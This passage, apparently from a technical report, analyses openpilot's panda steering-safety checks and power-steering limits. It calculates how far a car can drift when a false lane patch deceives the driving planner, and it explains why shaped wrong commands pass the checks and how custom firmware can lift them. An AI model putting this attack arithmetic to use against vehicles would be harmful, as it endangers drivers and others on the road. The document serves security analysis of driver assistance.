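The formula omits speed because the same torque balances roughly the same tyre force at any moderate or high speed, though the wheel angle is smaller the faster the car goes. Torque Interceptor 2's *Torque Limits*, the documentation for a hobbyist steering device, uses a similar argument to justify a fixed torque limit for all speeds. A fixed limit is reasonable only if it is low enough for highway driving, and the torque needed for parking is too high for that. The formula fails at walking pace, where much of the torque goes into scrubbing the tyres against the road. If the EPS amplifies a request more at low speed than at high speed, c varies with speed.

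**Tyre forces** also change c. A heavier load on the front axle generally increases it, so the same torque produces less lateral acceleration. Close to the limit of grip, the tyres' tendency to straighten weakens and c falls, so the same torque turns the wheels further. A lateral acceleration of 2 m/s² is far from that limit on dry asphalt, but on ice the tyres may slide at around 1 m/s², and a torque that is harmless on a dry road could turn the wheels far enough to start a skid.

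Many roads slope down by about 2% from the centre to the edge so that rain drains off, which makes it easier for an attacker to steer a car towards the edge than towards the centre. This camber changes the lateral acceleration the car can reach by about 0.2 m/s², so the Bolt could reach 2.2 m/s² towards the edge but only 1.8 m/s² towards the centre. In a bend with 6% banking, the change is about 0.6 m/s².

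**The driver's grip** can matter more than any of these on an ordinary dry road. If the driver resists with 1 N·m, which takes only about 5 N at the rim, the Bolt's lateral acceleration drops from 2.0 to 1.3 m/s². The real reduction may be larger, because power steering amplifies the driver's effort and some systems also reduce their own torque when they detect resistance. Torque Interceptor 2 does this to make its steering easier to overcome. If the driver has both hands off the wheel, the attack can use the full torque until the driver takes hold.

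A manufacturer who wants a true acceleration limit therefore has to measure lateral acceleration, or estimate it from speed and wheel angle, and reduce the torque when the acceleration gets too high. Becker and colleagues list such a limit as a separate requirement but give its value in m/s² as "TBD".

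## The limits in openpilot's safety code

openpilot's limits are easier to establish than those inside the power steering, because comma.ai publishes the code that checks every steering command. Anyone can read the thresholds and work out which wrong commands would get past them.

This panda safety code is a fairly small C program, which comma.ai now keeps in its opendbc repository.

### What the code has to guarantee

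comma.ai's *Safety* page sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react safely.

In 2018 comma.ai gave developers who were adding new cars numerical limits for the second requirement. After a completely wrong steering command or a sudden loss of steering torque in a bend, the driver should have at least 1 second before the car significantly deviates from its path. The driver should also need less than 3 N·m of extra torque to correct the steering.

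"Significantly" is vague. comma.ai gave crossing a lane line as an example for the loss of torque in a bend, but it gave no distance for a wrong command. Its current documentation gives 1 m in 0.9 seconds.

comma.ai's claim that none of this depends on the neural network rests on how it classes the main computer. It rates that computer as "quality management" under ISO 26262, so it treats a wrong path as poor quality with no safety implications. Its argument is that the driver supervises at all times and that no driver assistance on the market guarantees correct perception or planning.

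comma.ai's classification seems to conflict with NHTSA's ASIL D rating for excessive steering, but NHTSA assumed no torque limit. The classification is defensible if the panda and the EPS keep the car easy to control whatever the network outputs.

### The torque check

For each torque command, the panda calculates the highest torque it will accept at that moment and compares the command with it. In simplified form:

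```
# Positive torque steers left. The check for the right is a mirror image.

if controls_allowed:
    highest = the smallest of:
        MAX
        max(last, 0) + RISE
        max(interval_start, 0) + BURST
        max(last - FALL, ceiling)
    accept the command if torque <= highest
else:
    accept the command only if torque == 0

if the command fails:
    do not send it
    last = 0
    interval_start = 0
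```

When the panda powers up, it sends nothing on the CAN bus until the software selects a safety mode, according to the README of comma.ai's *opendbc* repository. After that, the variable `controls_allowed` determines whether steering commands may pass. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, turning on cruise control sets the variable to true, and cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake sets it to false. This part of the code meets the first requirement, and a misdirection attack doesn't affect it.

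**Maximum and rise.** `MAX` is the largest torque that openpilot may ever request. `RISE` is the largest increase from one message to the next.

The panda limits how fast torque may rise, but not how fast it may fall. It accepts a drop from full torque to zero in a single message, because comma.ai considers it always safe for a driver-supervised system to do nothing. This is reasonable on a straight road. In a bend, the car needs torque to stay in its lane, so an attack that makes openpilot stop steering has much the same effect as one that steers the car towards the outside of the bend.

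The `RISE` rule limits how much torque can grow per message, so if a software fault made the main computer send ten times as many messages, torque could rise ten times as fast without breaking the rule. The panda therefore also enforces a **real-time limit**. It stores the torque at the start of each quarter-second and allows it to grow by at most `BURST` before the next quarter-second begins. A misdirection attack doesn't change the message rate, so it never reaches this limit.

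The torque ceiling in the last line of the calculation depends on the make of car. On Toyotas, it is the torque that the steering motor reports, plus a permitted error. On many other makes, including GM, it depends on how hard the driver is pushing against the system. If the previous torque was above the ceiling, each new message must lower the torque by at least `FALL` until it is back under the ceiling.

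The panda drops an excessive command entirely, rather than trimming it to the permitted value, and resets its stored value for the last torque to zero. If the main computer then repeats a command of 900 units, the panda compares 900 with zero and drops that command too. Steering resumes only when the commands start again from close to zero.

### A Toyota at full torque

The Toyota values are in the car's internal torque units, and openpilot sends 100 steering messages a second.

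| Limit | Value for Toyotas | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `MAX` | 1,500 units | largest torque in either direction |
| `RISE` | 15 units per message | zero to maximum in 1.0 s |
| `FALL` | 25 units per message | maximum to zero in 0.6 s |
| `BURST` | 450 units per quarter-second | 1,800 units a second, 20% above the normal rise |
| Permitted error | 350 units | how far a command may exceed the motor's reported torque |

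Suppose the car is driving straight with no steering torque when a patch on the road makes the planner request full torque to the left. The first message can carry at most 15 units, the second 30, and so on. If the motor follows promptly, the command reaches 1,500 units with the hundredth message, one second after the attack began.

The torque command can rise at its full rate of 1,500 units a second only if the motor keeps up, because the command can't exceed the delivered torque by more than 350 units. At that rate, the command rises by 350 units in about 0.23 seconds, so a motor that lags by more than that slows it down. If the electric power steering (EPS) delivers no torque, the command stops just below 350 units. If the EPS delivers only 600 units, the command can rise to 950. This limit keeps openpilot from building up a large demand that the car would suddenly carry out when the EPS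 started to respond.

comma.ai used to be stricter. Its older rule for Toyotas required at least 1.5 seconds from zero to maximum, which is 10 units per message. The later figure of 15 came with a new steering controller, and openpilot's Toyota code kept the slower rise for cars that still used an older one. The maximum of 1,500 and the permitted error of 350 are the same in the more recent opendbc code.

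The change has a moderate effect on the car's motion. opendbc's page *toyota camry 2021 24* gives a maximum lateral acceleration of about 2.37 m/s² for that Camry. If this corresponds to 1,500 torque units, half a second of rising torque produces about 1.2 m/s², an average jerk of 2.4 m/s³. Under the older rule, the average jerk would have been 1.6 m/s³. Both values are well below the 5 m/s³ limit in UN Regulation 79 and ISO 11270.

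comma.ai has a test for this kind of calculation. *openpilot docs*, the documentation for version 0.9.7, lists a lateral-limits test that calculates the jerk over half a second for one car model after another. The panda itself performs no such calculation for torque cars. It has no estimate of the sideways acceleration that a given torque will cause, so it cannot correct for a sloping road or an unusually light steering rack.

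### When the driver resists

GM cars show how the driver's torque lowers the ceiling. openpilot's maximum for them is 300 units, equal to 3 N·m. If the driver pushes against the system with a torque of T newton-metres, the ceiling in units is

ceiling = 300 + 4 × (65 − 100 × T)

but never more than 300 or less than zero. Up to 0.65 N·m of resistance changes nothing, so a hand resting on the wheel doesn't disturb the steering. Above that the ceiling falls quickly, and at 1.4 N·m it is zero. At the rim of the wheel, 1.4 N·m is a force of about 7 N, far below the 50 N in UN Regulation 79.

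The torque can fall gradually. openpilot sends GM cars about 33 steering messages a second, and the torque has to fall by only 15 units with each message. From full torque, the system may therefore keep applying a decreasing torque for another 0.6 seconds.

This is probably the most useful limit against a misdirection attack, because it adjusts to the driver's torque on the wheel rather than staying fixed. It can help even before the driver understands what is happening. If the driver holds the wheel firmly while the system is turning it, the sensor measures opposing torque and the limit drops.

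The Toyota version of the check has no such term. How easily a driver can overpower openpilot in a Toyota depends mainly on the EPS, although pressing the brake pedal still cancels openpilot's steering immediately.

### Cars steered by angle or curvature

For cars that take angle or curvature commands, the panda limits how much the command can change from one message to the next, and it allows smaller changes at higher speeds.

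Unlike the torque check, the angle check also limits how fast a command may return towards straight ahead. A zero-torque command only releases the wheel, but a zero-angle command makes the EPS turn the wheel back to the centre, and a sudden one would swing the car out of a bend.

The 2023–24 Toyota RAV4 takes angle commands. At 25 m/s (56 mph) and above, openpilot may increase the steering-wheel angle by up to 0.15° per message, or 7.5° per second at 50 messages a second. This limit is less than a third of the 25° per second in the openpilot version that Sato and colleagues attacked. openpilot's developers estimate that increasing the angle at 7.5° per second produces a lateral jerk of about 2.0 m/s³ at 75 mph, and that decreasing it at the allowed 13° per second produces about 3.5 m/s³.

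They also considered the case where the looser low-speed limits apply at 75 mph. The jerk would then be up to 4.9 m/s³, just inside the ISO limit. According to the same notes, the EPS has its own, stricter limits at all speeds.

#### Ford's curvature limits

*selfdrive.car.ford package*, part of openpilot's code documentation, describes a message sent 20 times a second on Ford cars that contains the curvature of the desired path and how fast that curvature changes, among other values. The power steering control module combines these values with its own data on speed and yaw rate (how fast the car is rotating), so openpilot cannot easily control the steering angle directly.

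The message describes the path with four numbers: sideways offset, angle, curvature and rate of change of curvature. The panda requires all of them except curvature to be zero, because openpilot could otherwise steer the car with the other three and bypass the curvature limit.

comma.ai's tests for Ford cars contain the following limits. The right-hand column gives the equivalent at 65 mph, from speed squared times curvature.

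| Limit | Value | Equivalent at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum curvature | 0.02 per metre (a 50 m radius) | about 17 m/s² |
| Increase per message | 0.0001 per metre | about 1.7 m/s³ |
| Decrease per message | 0.00015 per metre | about 2.5 m/s³ |
| Difference from the measured curvature | 0.002 per metre | about 1.7 m/s² |

At highway speed, the maximum curvature gives no protection, because the tyres would lose their grip at about half the lateral acceleration it allows. The limit on the difference between commanded and measured curvature doesn't cap the turn either, because the permitted command rises with the measured curvature as the car turns. Under these limits alone, a deceived planner could reach 3 m/s² in about 1.8 seconds and then keep turning the car harder. Any further protection would have to come from Ford's own steering module.

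The limit on the difference between commanded and actual curvature helps when the driver is holding the car straight against a false command. The command can then exceed the car's actual curvature by at most 0.002 per metre, so the car initially turns less sharply when the driver relaxes.

These thresholds depend on speed, so a wrong speed reading would make them wrong. The panda compares two separate speed signals from the car and stops openpilot from steering if they differ by more than 2 m/s.

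#### Direct limits on lateral acceleration

In 2025 comma.ai began to close this gap by limiting lateral acceleration directly. On Fords with the newer CAN FD data network, the panda calculates the largest curvature it accepts by dividing a maximum lateral acceleration of about 2.4 m/s² by the square of the speed. At 65 mph this is about 0.0029 per metre, a seventh of the old maximum. The 2.4 m/s² is the 3 m/s² in ISO 11270 minus an allowance for road banking, which the panda can't measure.

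For Teslas, which take angle commands, the panda uses a simple model of the car to convert the angle into lateral acceleration, and limits both the acceleration and the jerk. For these limits, comma.ai added the allowance for banking instead of subtracting it, because highway bends usually slope towards the inside, which reduces the tyre force a car needs to follow them. The resulting limits are about 3.6 m/s² for acceleration and about 3.6 m/s³ for jerk.

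An allowance meant for banked bends also applies on a flat, straight road, where the panda would accept lateral acceleration 20% above the UN ceiling of 3 m/s². openpilot's main software separately caps its own request at 3 m/s² after correcting for the slope of the road, so a deceived planner would normally be limited to that. But the correction is outside the safety code, so the panda doesn't enforce it.

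### Why wrong commands pass

In normal operation the panda almost never has to drop a steering command, because openpilot applies the same limits to its commands before sending them. Each make has a function on the main computer that reduces the steering controller's command to the nearest permitted value. *openpilot docs* lists `apply_driver_steer_torque_limits` and `apply_ford_curvature_limits`, for example.

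An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the limits. If a false lane makes the planner request full torque immediately, the shaping function turns that request into a series of small, permitted steps of 15, 30 and 45 units. The panda checks each step against its thresholds and accepts it.

The check can pass torque in the wrong direction. Suppose a Toyota is holding a right-hand bend with 600 units of torque to the right when an attack makes the planner request full torque to the left. The shaping function removes the 600 units in steps of 25, which takes 0.24 seconds, and then builds up 1,500 units to the left over the next second. After 1.24 seconds, the car is steering out of the bend with the maximum torque openpilot allows. If the motor has kept up with the commands, all 124 messages pass the check.

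The code could not easily do better without an image of the road, because the same 124 messages might be correct where a right-hand bend leads directly into a left-hand one.

The panda's strictest response is to drop the command altogether, but this doesn't help against an attack, because the shaping removes the excess torque before the command reaches the panda.

openpilot does have a separate warning for the driver when a turn needs more steering than the car can provide. It appears only after the steering has been at its limit for some time, about 0.4 seconds on the Camry according to opendbc. An attack that demands slightly less than the maximum wouldn't trigger it.

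The panda is meant to catch a different kind of failure, such as a crashed process, a programming error in the shaping function or a corrupted message. It is well designed for that, and it also lets comma.ai change the driving software freely, as it did when it replaced the path planner in *openpilot 0.10*.

Openpilot's safety code runs on the panda, which is missing when openpilot drives in the CARLA simulator. This complicates attack research, so *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) uses a "virtual Panda" that copies the panda's logic.

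### What the tests can establish

comma.ai tests this code much more thoroughly than most open-source software. According to the *opendbc* README, every change goes through these checks:

- A program called cppcheck searches the code for common errors and for violations of MISRA C:2012, a set of rules that car makers use to avoid risky constructions in the C language.
- The compiler treats every warning as an error.
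- Unit tests check the safety logic for each supported car variant.
- The unit tests must execute every line of the safety code at least once (100% line coverage).
- A mutation test deliberately inserts MISRA violations to see whether cppcheck finds them.

The Ford tests, for example, check the limit on curvature changes at speeds from 0 to 40 m/s in steps of 0.5 m/s. At each speed, and in both directions, they send a change exactly at the limit, which the panda must accept, and one slightly above it, which the panda must reject. Other tests check that the panda rejects any command with a non-zero path offset and stops the steering when the two speed signals disagree.

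comma.ai also runs tests with the software and the hardware in the loop, and in real cars, before each release.

All this is strong evidence that the panda enforces the numbers in its code. If a programmer accidentally changed the Toyota step from 15 to 150, a test would fail. But the tests contain the same thresholds as the code, so they can't show that 15 was a safe choice. If comma.ai had picked 150 from the start and written the tests to match, they would pass too.

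Line coverage counts a line as covered after it has run once, even if it gives a wrong answer for some combination of inputs that nobody tried. The mutation test, as the README describes it, concerns coding rules, not steering limits.

There is less evidence for the thresholds themselves. comma.ai says it wrote the panda limits after injection testing, in which testers deliberately send a car bad commands, but *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* gives no measurements from those tests. The half-second jerk test compares cars with a standard that doesn't include a driver's reaction or the width of a lane. None of the tests of the panda code involves a false lane, because the code's inputs would be the same whether the lane was real or false.

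Unit tests on ordinary computers also can't rule out a fault in the panda's microcontroller. comma.ai acknowledges that this chip is not ASIL D, the class that ISO 26262 would call for if the limiter were the only protection against excessive steering. If the chip fails, the EPS still has its own limits.

### Excessive actuation and modified versions

openpilot also has "excessive actuation" checks, which look at how the car actually moves instead of what openpilot has commanded. As comma.ai implemented them in 2025, they run on the main computer. They measure the car's lateral acceleration, correct it for the slope of the road, and react if it stays above roughly 6 m/s², twice the ISO value, for about a quarter of a second while openpilot is steering.

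This could reveal a car whose steering responds far more strongly than comma.ai expected. It is very unlikely to detect a misdirection attack, because a Camry limited to 2.4 m/s² would cross its lane line without coming near the threshold.

Many people drive with forks, modified versions of openpilot that other developers publish. Under the rules on comma.ai's *Safety* page, a fork must not disable or weaken driver monitoring or the excessive actuation checks. A fork that changes anything in the safety folder may not use the openpilot trademark. It must also keep the full set of safety tests, add tests for its changes, and pass them all.

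In practice, the rule about tests protects the numerical limits as well as the logic, because the tests contain the thresholds. If a developer raises the maximum torque for an existing car, the code will fail the original tests, and the developer would have to alter them to pass.

The rules place almost no restrictions on perception and planning. comma.ai invites developers to experiment with models, tuning, controls and sensors, so one fork may follow a false lane that another ignores. The same steering limits apply to both.

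comma.ai can enforce the rules only by banning offenders and their users from its servers. Official panda firmware leaves out the mode that sends any command without checks, but the *opendbc* README explains that developers can compile and install their own firmware with that mode included. For a car with altered firmware, the published limits are no guide to how hard an attack could steer it.

The ban on weakening driver monitoring also matters for the steering limits. comma.ai describes driver alertness as necessary but not sufficient for safe use, and *Limitations* says the driver should be ready to correct the steering at all times. A fork that kept every steering threshold but let the driver look at a phone could still be much less safe under attack.

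## How far a car can move while obeying the limits

The panda and the power steering accept any wrong command that stays below their thresholds, so how well the thresholds protect the car depends on how far such a command can move it before the driver steers back. Basic mechanics is enough to estimate this distance. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below use the limits that UN Regulation 79 and ISO 11270 share, 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration and 5 m/s³ of lateral jerk.

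### Drift on a straight road

Suppose a car is driving along the centre of a straight lane when a misdirection attack begins, and the system steers to one side as hard as the limits allow. The lateral acceleration rises evenly with jerk J until it reaches its maximum A, which takes A/J seconds. During the rise, at time t:

lateral acceleration = J t

sideways speed u = J t² / 2

deviation y = J t³ / 6

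After that, the acceleration stays at A. If s is the time since the end of the rise:

u = A² / (2J) + A s

y = A³ / (6J²) + A² s / (2J) + A s² / 2

With J = 5 and A = 3, the rise takes 0.6 seconds. By then the car is 0.18 m off centre and moving sideways at 0.9 m/s. On a highway, where the lane margin is 0.735 m, it touches the lane line s seconds later, where 0.18 + 0.9s + 1.5s² = 0.735. This gives s = 0.38, so the car reaches the line 0.98 seconds after it started to turn.

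| Time (s) | Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | Sideways speed (m/s) | Deviation (m) | Point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 | |
| 0.60 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.18 | acceleration reaches its maximum |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.285 | lane line on a narrow local road |
| 0.98 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.735 | lane line on a highway |
| 1.10 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.00 | comma.ai's 1 m deviation |
| 1.50 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 | |
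| 2.50 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 7.3 | about two highway lanes over |

The deviation grows very slowly at first because it depends on the cube of time. After 0.05 seconds, the length of one openpilot camera frame, the car has moved 0.1 mm. After 0.5 seconds it has moved about 10 cm, a thousand times as far.

The jerk limit gives the driver only about 0.3 extra seconds, however long the attack lasts. Once the acceleration has reached 3 m/s², the car is just 4.5 cm from where it would be if the full acceleration had started 0.3 seconds late.

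Forward speed does not appear in the formulas, so a car at 45 mph reaches the line as quickly as one at 65 mph if the same lateral limits apply to both. The faster car covers more road in that time, so the attack has to work over a longer distance. In 0.98 seconds, the car travels about 20 m at 45 mph and 28 m at 65 mph.

The last row of the table is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because the attack would have to keep deceiving the camera while the car moved two lanes to the side. At 65 mph, the car travels 72 m in the 2.5 seconds this takes. The full-size patch that Sato and colleagues designed is 36 m long, and a car at that speed passes over it in about 1.2 seconds.

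### comma.ai's figure of 0.9 seconds

The footnote in *Safety* that gives 0.9 seconds for a 1 m deviation cites two standards, ISO 11270 and ISO 15622. ISO 15622 covers adaptive cruise control, so the lateral limits must come from ISO 11270. comma.ai doesn't show the calculation, so the following is a reconstruction.

If the car's sideways acceleration rises evenly, the car takes 1.10 seconds to move 1 m, which is too long. If it accelerates sideways at 3 m/s² from the start, it takes √(2 × 1 / 3) = 0.82 seconds, which is slightly too short.

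The best fit comes from treating the jerk limit as an average over half a second and using all of it. Lateral acceleration jumps to 2.5 m/s² at once and stays there for half a second, after which the car is 0.31 m off centre and moving sideways at 1.25 m/s. Acceleration then jumps to 3 m/s², and the car reaches 1 m off centre after 0.88 seconds in total, which rounds to 0.9. comma.ai's own test of lateral limits also measures jerk over half a second, which makes this explanation more likely.

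It isn't proof, though. A constant 2.4 m/s², the limit that comma.ai now uses for newer Fords, gives 0.91 seconds.

| Deviation | Even rise at 5 m/s³ | Half-second average, fully used | 3 m/s² from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.285 m (local road line) | 0.70 s | 0.48 s | 0.44 s |
| 0.735 m (highway line) | 0.98 s | 0.76 s | 0.70 s |
| 1 m | 1.10 s | 0.88 s | 0.82 s |
| 3.7 m | 1.86 s | 1.64 s | 1.57 s |

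The averaging leaves the driver with about 0.22 seconds less, which is most of the time the jerk limit adds. A real steering motor can't change the acceleration instantly, so an actual car's results would fall somewhere between the first two columns.

Under the ISO limits, the driver also doesn't quite get the 1 second that comma.ai required of developers in 2018, at least if a "significant" deviation means leaving the lane. After 1 second at these limits, the car has moved 0.78 m if lateral acceleration rises evenly, and 1.31 m if it rises as abruptly as the half-second average allows. Both distances are past the highway line.

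According to the documentation for Torque Interceptor 2, the hobbyist steering device, its limit on the rate of torque prevents the car from deviating from a standard 3.7 m lane in less than 1.7 seconds when driving straight. This most naturally means that the car can move 3.7 m sideways in 1.7 seconds. That time is between the 1.64 and 1.86 seconds in the table, so the device would permit about as sharp a swerve as Regulation 79 does.

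A centred car that moves 3.7 m, the width of a whole lane, ends up in the middle of the next lane. If the acceleration rises evenly for the full 1.7 seconds, the jerk is 6 × 3.7 / 1.7³ = 4.5 m/s³, and the car crosses the highway line after 0.99 seconds.

The sentence could also mean that the car may not *leave* a 3.7 m wide lane in less than 1.7 seconds. The RAV4 leaves such a lane after moving only 0.785 m, so the permitted jerk would be just under 1 m/s³, a far stricter limit. The documentation includes no calculation showing which meaning the developers intended.

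### Stopping the sideways motion

Once the driver steers back with a lateral acceleration b, the car moves a further u² / (2b) sideways before it stops drifting. In the table, b is 3 m/s², on the assumption that the driver corrects as hard as the system was steering the wrong way. The reaction times are 1 second, from comma.ai's 2018 requirement, and 2.5 seconds, from Sato and colleagues.

| Driver steers back after | Deviation at that moment | Sideways speed | Further distance | Largest deviation |
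|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0.78 m | 2.1 m/s | 0.74 m | 1.5 m |
| 2.5 s | 7.3 m | 6.6 m/s | 7.3 m | 14.6 m |

Stopping the drift takes nearly as much room as the drift did, because the driver has to remove the sideways speed at the same rate the system built it up. A driver who reacts after 1 second ends up about 0.8 m over the highway line. That is harmless next to an empty hard shoulder but could easily cause a collision with a truck alongside. If the driver reacts after 2.5 seconds, the car needs the width of four lanes, and few roads have that much free space.

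Steering back harder reduces the deviation but does not keep the car in its lane. With a correction of 5 m/s², the largest deviation is 1.2 m for the driver who reacts faster and 11.7 m for the one who reacts slower. Even the faster-reacting driver's car had crossed the line before the correction began.

To keep the car inside the lane line on the highway with a 3 m/s² correction, the driver would have to be steering back within 0.78 seconds. On the narrow local road, the driver would have 0.58 seconds, which is before the lateral acceleration reaches its maximum.

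These figures are still optimistic because they assume that the car switches instantly from 3 m/s² in one direction to 3 m/s² in the other. If the driver takes 0.6 seconds to make that change, a jerk of 10 m/s³, the car's sideways speed is the same at the end of the change as at the start, so the change only adds distance. The faster driver's car moves another 1.4 m, which raises its largest deviation from 1.5 m to about 3 m. The slower driver's largest deviation is almost 19 m.

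### A Camry at openpilot's limits

Many cars steer less sharply than the regulation permits. In the 2021–24 Toyota Camry, for example, openpilot takes 1.0 second to build up to full torque, which produces about 2.37 m/s² of lateral acceleration. If the acceleration rises evenly with the torque, the jerk is about 2.37 m/s³.

| | At the UN and ISO limits | Camry with openpilot |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses the local road line | 0.70 s | 0.90 s |
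| Crosses the highway line | 0.98 s | 1.23 s |
| Deviation after 1.0 s | 0.78 m | 0.40 m |
| Largest deviation, driver steers back after 1.0 s | 1.5 m | 0.63 m |
| Deviation after 2.5 s | 7.3 m | 4.8 m |
| Largest deviation, driver steers back after 2.5 s | 14.6 m | 8.6 m |

(The lane lines here are at the RAV4's margins, to keep the columns comparable. The Camry is a little narrower and has slightly more room.)

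Under these assumptions, the lower limits make the attack fail if the driver reacts after 1 second, because the car stops drifting about 10 cm inside the highway line. But this result is sensitive to how quickly the driver reverses the steering. If that again takes 0.6 seconds, the largest deviation is 1.4 m.

If a driver needs 2.5 seconds to react, the car leaves its lane long before then even under the lower limits, which only reduce how far it goes past the line.

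comma.ai's older rule, which took 1.5 seconds to reach full torque, would delay the crossing of the highway line from 1.23 to 1.41 seconds. That is a fairly small gain for a rise that takes half as long again, since the early part of the drift is slow in any case.

### From steering-wheel rate to jerk

Some limits apply to how fast the steering wheel turns, and the formulas above need a jerk. By simple geometry, a car with wheelbase L whose front wheels are turned by a small angle δ follows a curve of radius L/δ, so its lateral acceleration is v²δ/L. At constant speed, the jerk is therefore

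J = v² ω / L

where ω is the rate at which the front wheels turn, in radians per second. This is the steering-wheel rate divided by the steering ratio.

For the 2017 RAV4 (wheelbase 2.65 m, ratio about 16.9), this gives:

| Speed | Jerk when the steering wheel turns at 25° per second | Steering-wheel rate that produces 5 m/s³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 1.0 m/s³ | 128° per second |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 3.9 m/s³ | 32° per second |
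| 29 m/s (65 mph) | 8.2 m/s³ | 15° per second |

The openpilot version that Sato and colleagues attacked limits steering to 25° per second. A fixed limit like this allows more lateral jerk on the highway than in town, because the jerk at a given steering rate grows with the square of the speed.

At high speed, however, the formula overstates the jerk. openpilot's developers estimate that 7.5° per second on a newer Toyota produces about 2.0 m/s³ at 75 mph, assuming a steering ratio of 13.7. With that ratio and the newer RAV4's wheelbase of 2.69 m, the formula gives 4.0 m/s³, twice as much. The developers' other estimates for 75 mph are also half what the formula gives.

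Tyre slip is the likely reason. Most cars are built to understeer, meaning that they turn less than the angle of their wheels suggests, and increasingly so at higher speed. The usual correction is

J = v² ω / (L × (1 + v² / v_c²))

where v_c is the speed at which slip halves the car's response to the steering wheel. The developers' figures imply a v_c of about 75 mph. If the older RAV4 behaves similarly, 25° per second at 65 mph produces about 4.7 m/s³ instead of 8.2.

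With a steady jerk of 4.7 m/s³ and no cap on acceleration, a car crosses the highway line after 0.98 seconds. Sato and colleagues' simulated highway attack took 0.97 seconds. Given the assumptions, such close agreement is probably partly coincidence, but it suggests that the corrected formula is roughly right and that the attack used most of what the rate limit allowed.

### What the formulas leave out

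The formulas ignore the time a real car needs to respond. The planner has to react to the false lane, the motor has to turn the wheel, and the tyres have to build up sideways force. The crossing times above are too short by the total of these delays if they are measured from the moment the patch enters the camera's view. openpilot's developers note that Toyota's interface for angle commands can respond with more delay than the one for torque commands.

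A delay before the car starts to drift helps drivers only if they notice something wrong before then. A driver with their hands on the wheel may feel it turn before the car moves, and can use any lag after that to react.

The formulas also treat the car as a single point on a flat surface, as highway engineers do when they design curves. According to the National Academies Press, the load on each tyre shifts during cornering, braking and hill climbing, so vehicles, especially trucks, may skid or roll over at lower lateral accelerations than this model predicts. This hardly matters for a car on dry asphalt at 3 m/s², which is far below the limit of grip. It matters more for loaded trucks and for the driver's correction, which may be much sharper.

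A flat road is a reasonable assumption on straight stretches. If the road slopes down 2% towards the edge and this adds 0.2 m/s² to the maximum acceleration, the car reaches the highway line only about 0.01 seconds sooner.

Assuming that the car starts in the centre of its lane gives the driver more time to react. A car that starts 20 cm closer to the line crosses it after 0.87 seconds, compared with 0.98 seconds from the centre.

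### Curves and withheld steering

On a curve, an attack can make the car leave its lane just by stopping it from steering into the curve.

A car at 29 m/s on a curve of 500 m radius needs a lateral acceleration of 29² / 500 = 1.7 m/s² to stay in its lane. If a false lane makes the system straighten the wheel, the lateral acceleration falls to zero and the car travels straight while the lane curves away from it at 1.7 m/s². With a jerk of 5 m/s³, the car crosses the highway line on the outside of the curve in about 1.1 seconds.

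The car stays within every limit throughout. The cap applies to total lateral acceleration, which has fallen, and the steering wheel has turned by only about 5° by simple geometry, or somewhat more with tyre slip. Even an instant drop of 1.7 m/s² would satisfy the half-second jerk rule in Regulation 79, and the car would then cross the line after 0.93 seconds.

The table compares this with attacks that steer as hard as the 3 m/s² cap allows, on the same curve and with the same constant jerk of 5 m/s³.

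| What the deceived system does | Acceleration relative to the lane | Crosses the highway line | Deviation after 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers towards the inside | 1.3 m/s² | 1.19 s | 3.7 m |
| Straightens the wheel | 1.7 m/s² | 1.10 s | 4.6 m |
| Steers towards the outside | 4.7 m/s² | 0.96 s | 9.8 m |

An attack that straightens the wheel in a curve makes the car reach the lane line only 0.14 seconds later than one that steers out of the curve at full strength. The two attacks differ much more after that, because the full-strength attack has only just reached its full acceleration when the car reaches the line.

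Withholding steering makes a car leave its lane faster on a sharper curve. At 29 m/s, a curve of 280 m radius requires a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², the UN limit. A car that stops steering there leaves its lane as quickly as a car on a straight road that steers to one side at that limit.

Recovering is also harder on a curve, because the driver has to supply the 1.7 m/s² that the 500 m curve needs before any steering brings the car back towards its lane. If the driver steers back after 1 second with a total of 3 m/s², only 1.3 m/s² is left to stop the outward drift. The car ends up 1.3 m off its path, compared with 1.5 m for the full attack on a straight road.

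This is a difficult case for the claim in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* that "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a driver-supervised system. The claim holds up well on a straight road. With no steering torque, a 2% road slope pulls the car sideways at roughly 0.2 m/s², so the car takes about 2.7 seconds to reach the highway line.

On a flat curve at 65 mph, a car that suddenly stops steering takes at least 2.5 seconds to reach the line only if the curve is very gentle, with a radius of 3.6 km or more. For it to take at least 1 second, the radius has to be at least about 570 m. comma.ai's 2018 requirement for a sudden loss of torque in a bend was 1 second, and by this arithmetic a curve with a 500 m radius narrowly fails it.

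Cars steered by torque can take longer to cross the line than this result suggests, for two reasons. First, the steering fades gradually, because the wheel needs a moment to return to the centre after the torque disappears and openpilot reduces the torque in steps. On the Camry, removing the torque needed for the 500 m curve takes about 0.43 seconds, so the car reaches the line after 1.14 seconds. Second, many curves are banked, so gravity provides part of the force that turns the car. With a 6% bank, a car that loses all its steering torque at once crosses the line after about 1.16 seconds instead of 0.93.

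For cars steered by angle, "nothing" could mean either that the system releases the wheel or that it commands an angle of zero. The driver can turn a released wheel freely, but if a false lane makes the system command an angle of zero, the power steering holds the wheel straight and the driver has to push against it.

In context, comma.ai's sentence is mainly about responsibility. The company goes on to say that drivers must never rely on the car to take or maintain an action, and can rely on it only not to do things such as jerking the wheel. The sentence is defensible in that sense, because a driver who is already holding the wheel and following the curve can take over when the assistance fades. But it wrongly describes where the car goes on any curve sharp enough that the car leaves its lane before the driver reacts.

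ISO 11270 is stricter about the loss of steering and requires a smooth fade-out when the system changes from active to standby. This helps when the system switches itself off, but a system that follows a false lane out of a curve stays active throughout, so nothing triggers a fade-out or a warning to the driver that the system has stopped following the road.

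## Attack experiments with steering limits in place

The crossing times calculated so far assume that a deceived system steers the wrong way continuously and as hard as its limits allow. A real attack may cause less steering, because the camera captures a patch from a new position in every frame and the software may detect the true lane again before the car has drifted far. Experiments can show how much of the permitted steering an attack uses.

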